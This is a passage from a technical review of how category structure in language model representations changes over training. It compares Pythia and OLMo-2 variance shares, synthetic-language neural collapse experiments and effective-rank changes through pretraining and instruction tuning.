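| Early peak | 15–21%, at steps 64–512 | 20.1%, at 1 billion tokens |
| Low point | about 6%, at steps 4,000–32,000 | 8.3%, at 21 billion tokens |
| Later rise | by a factor of 1.5–1.8 in four of six models | to 12.4%, at 1.3 trillion tokens |
| End of main training | about 5–11% | 10.8%, at 4 trillion tokens |

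Both families train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so Pythia's low points fall between 8 and 67 billion tokens. The within-token share moved in the opposite direction, and in Pythia it fell to 66–68% at the category peak before rising above 83%. Two Pythia models deviate from the pattern. The 6.9B model recovered by a factor of only 1.12, and the 1B model declined to 4.6%, which Abrahao cannot explain.

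Abrahao set four criteria for OLMo-2 before extracting representations from any version except the untrained one. The model met three: an early peak in the between-category share, a low point followed by a partial recovery, and an early dip in the within-token share. It failed the fourth, which required the CDNV between clusters to be at least 1.3 times as high at the end as at its early minimum. The CDNV rose from 3.33 to 4.05, a factor of 1.21.

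Using the final model's clusters could create part of the late recovery, because k-means fitted them to the final representations, so they should fit late versions of the model better than earlier ones. Parts of speech are not derived from the representations, and with them the between-category share in OLMo-2 still peaked at 12.8%, fell to 5.0% and recovered to 8.4%. The recovery therefore does not depend on clustering.

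The position of the low point in OLMo-2 is less certain. The lowest value comes from the version at 21 billion tokens, but no public version exists between 1 billion and 21 billion, so the true minimum could lie anywhere in that gap. Abrahao considers the agreement with Pythia notable, but the 21 billion figure depends partly on which versions are available.

The between-category share can also fall without the categories moving closer together. In OLMo-2, it fell from 20.1% at its peak to 10.8% at the end of main training. If the variance between categories stayed constant, a 1.86-fold increase in total variance would produce this fall. The model could have kept its category structure and added detail about the context. Reporting the absolute variances and the typical length of the representations would distinguish added detail from lost category structure.

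### Meaning before labels in synthetic languages

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a network would group inputs by meaning before its representations collapsed by label. They used artificial languages so that they knew every attribute that could organise the representations. Theory predicts the collapse because each input has exactly one correct label and the network trains on the same inputs for 10,000 epochs.

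Their main method is representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of similarities and comes from neuroscience. It has three steps:

1. Take the last-layer representations of all n inputs and compute the dot product of every pair. This gives an n × n table, with 640,000 entries for the 800 inputs of the colour and shape language.
2. Build two reference tables. The semantic table counts the attributes that two inputs share. The label table contains 1 if two inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise. For unequal labels, the SELI geometry replaces the label table.
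3. Compute the Pearson correlation of the network's table with each reference table, and repeat this throughout training.

In the colour and shape language, full label collapse alone gives a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic table, and pure attribute structure gives the same correlation with the label table. A semantic correlation is therefore clear evidence of attribute structure only if it exceeds 0.71 or remains when same-label pairs are excluded.

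In this language, the semantic correlation came close to 1 in some networks after a few dozen epochs and then declined, while the correlation with the label table kept rising. The largest networks, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, had the clearest attribute structure early on and the most complete label structure at the end, so too little capacity does not explain the early grouping by meaning. The semantic correlation also rose and then fell when same-label pairs were removed.

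The attribute-level collapse score, which divides the variance within attribute groups by the variance between them, also indicated the strongest attribute structure early in training. Suppose each representation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With two colours and four shapes, the colour means have a variance of 1/2 and the shape means a variance of 3/4. The score for colour is then (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5. Dividing this by 6, the score at full label collapse, gives a normalised score of 0.25. The normalised score for shape is 0.5. The score is therefore above zero even when the attribute structure is perfect, and its best possible value differs between attributes.

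The other two languages are closer to natural language. In one, sentences follow a fixed template, and the category of the object to be predicted depends on both the subject and the verb. There are 10 categories of subjects, 10 of verbs and 100 of objects, and some categories are much more frequent than others. The semantic structure again peaked early and then weakened, but at the end the similarities still contained some structure beyond the labels.

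In the third language, sentences have a tree structure that determines which earlier word the category of the final word depends on, and this need not be the nearest word. All the networks first grouped contexts by the relevant category, so they had learned to use the tree. Those with 8 or 16 dimensions kept much of this grouping to the end of training, while wider ones lost more of it. This language has 16 labels, and a simplex ETF of 16 vectors needs 15 dimensions, so a network with 8 dimensions could not have reached full label collapse.

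A simplified model may explain why meaning comes first. It represents each input by adding one learned vector per feature and scaling the sum to length 1. A red circle has three features: red, circle and a unique identification number. Each label has 100 inputs. Zhao and colleagues derive how the representations move in the first training step. Before scaling, the representation of a red circle moves towards the output row for "red circle" with a weight of 201, and towards the rows for the four other labels that include "red" or "circle" with a weight of 100 each. The identification number contributes only 1 of the 201 because it occurs in one input, whereas hundreds of inputs update the vectors for red and circle.

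Later in training, the model can use the identification numbers to place each input individually. Zhao and colleagues prove that at the lowest possible loss, every representation points exactly along the output row of its own label. The proof holds the output rows fixed as a simplex ETF and assumes that training reaches the minimum. Without the scaling to length 1, representations can keep growing longer instead of turning towards their label, and the semantic structure remains.

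### Where the two accounts disagree

Zhao and colleagues conclude that grouping by meaning is temporary if the network has enough capacity and time. Abrahao argues that real models end differently, because category structure partly returns. The two studies use different measures, but the synthetic result can be expressed as shares of variance. With pure attribute structure, 40% of the variance lies between the two colours and 60% between the four shapes. At full label collapse, these shares are 14% and 43%. They stay above zero because a few large groups of equally distant labels still have different means.

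The studies differ more on what replaces the categories than on the late recovery. In the synthetic languages, the variance within each label shrinks during training, so inputs with the same label converge and the networks discard everything except the label. In Pythia, differences between contexts with the same next token account for a growing share of the variance after the early peak. The weakening of categories in Pythia is therefore not the start of a label collapse that later reverses. The model seems instead to add information about the context.

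Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Abrahao |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 800 to 10,000 inputs, repeated for 10,000 epochs | Natural text, up to 4 trillion tokens of training |
| Continuations | One label per input | Often several plausible tokens |
| Classes and dimensions | Enough dimensions for a simplex ETF in the wider networks | On the larger vocabulary, 12 to 34 times as many tokens as dimensions |
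| Predictions per input | One, at the end | One at every position |
| Layer | Last | Second-to-last |

Repetition is probably the most important difference, because memorising where to place each input helps little when most of the text is new. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training on fresh data may change the outcome and leave that question for future work.

Shared continuations could also preserve the categories. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that when contexts have several possible next tokens, the final arrangement reflects which tokens can follow which contexts. In their analysis, the network learns the strongest patterns first, such as animals versus plants, and the weaker ones later. A broad pattern would then remain, but its share of the variance would be large early on and shrink as finer patterns grew. This would explain the rise and fall in Pythia, but not the recovery. The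 theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens.

The choice of layer may also contribute. Zhao and colleagues found that label structure was generally strongest near the output and that semantic structure could persist in earlier layers, particularly in the colour and shape language. Measuring OLMo-2 at its last layer would test whether the choice of layer matters. A more direct comparison would be to train one network on a fixed set of synthetic inputs and another on a constant supply of new ones, then compute the similarity tables and variance shares for each.

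### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Abrahao's largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and none of his models had further training to follow instructions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), studied Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion, and an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion. They did not use classes. Instead they measured the effective rank of the total covariance. If p_j is the fraction of the variance along direction j, the effective rank is

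exp(−(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …)).

It equals k if the variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others. In the three-class example, the fractions are 5/9 and 4/9, which gives 1.99 out of a possible 2.

Li and colleagues measured representations of the last token in 15,000 web texts and found three phases in both model families. The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on questions that require longer context came during the contraction. Abrahao's category peak also comes early, but he leaves comparing the two timelines for later work.

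Li and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on directions with little variance. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced accuracy on science questions from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo-2 7B. Removing the top directions had little effect. A collapse score that sums variance over all directions can therefore depend mostly on directions that matter little for such a task.

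The instruction-tuned model, Tülu 3.1, went through three stages after its initial training. The effective rank rose during the first two, in which the model learned from example answers and then from human preferences between pairs of answers. It fell during the third, reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that could be checked automatically. After this stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256, which suggests its answers had become less varied.

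These changes do not show that the classes loosened in the first two stages and tightened in the third. The effective rank falls if contexts with the same next token move closer together along minor directions, but it also falls if the class means come to lie along fewer directions. Splitting the variance of the saved Tülu versions into within-token and between-token shares would distinguish the two cases.
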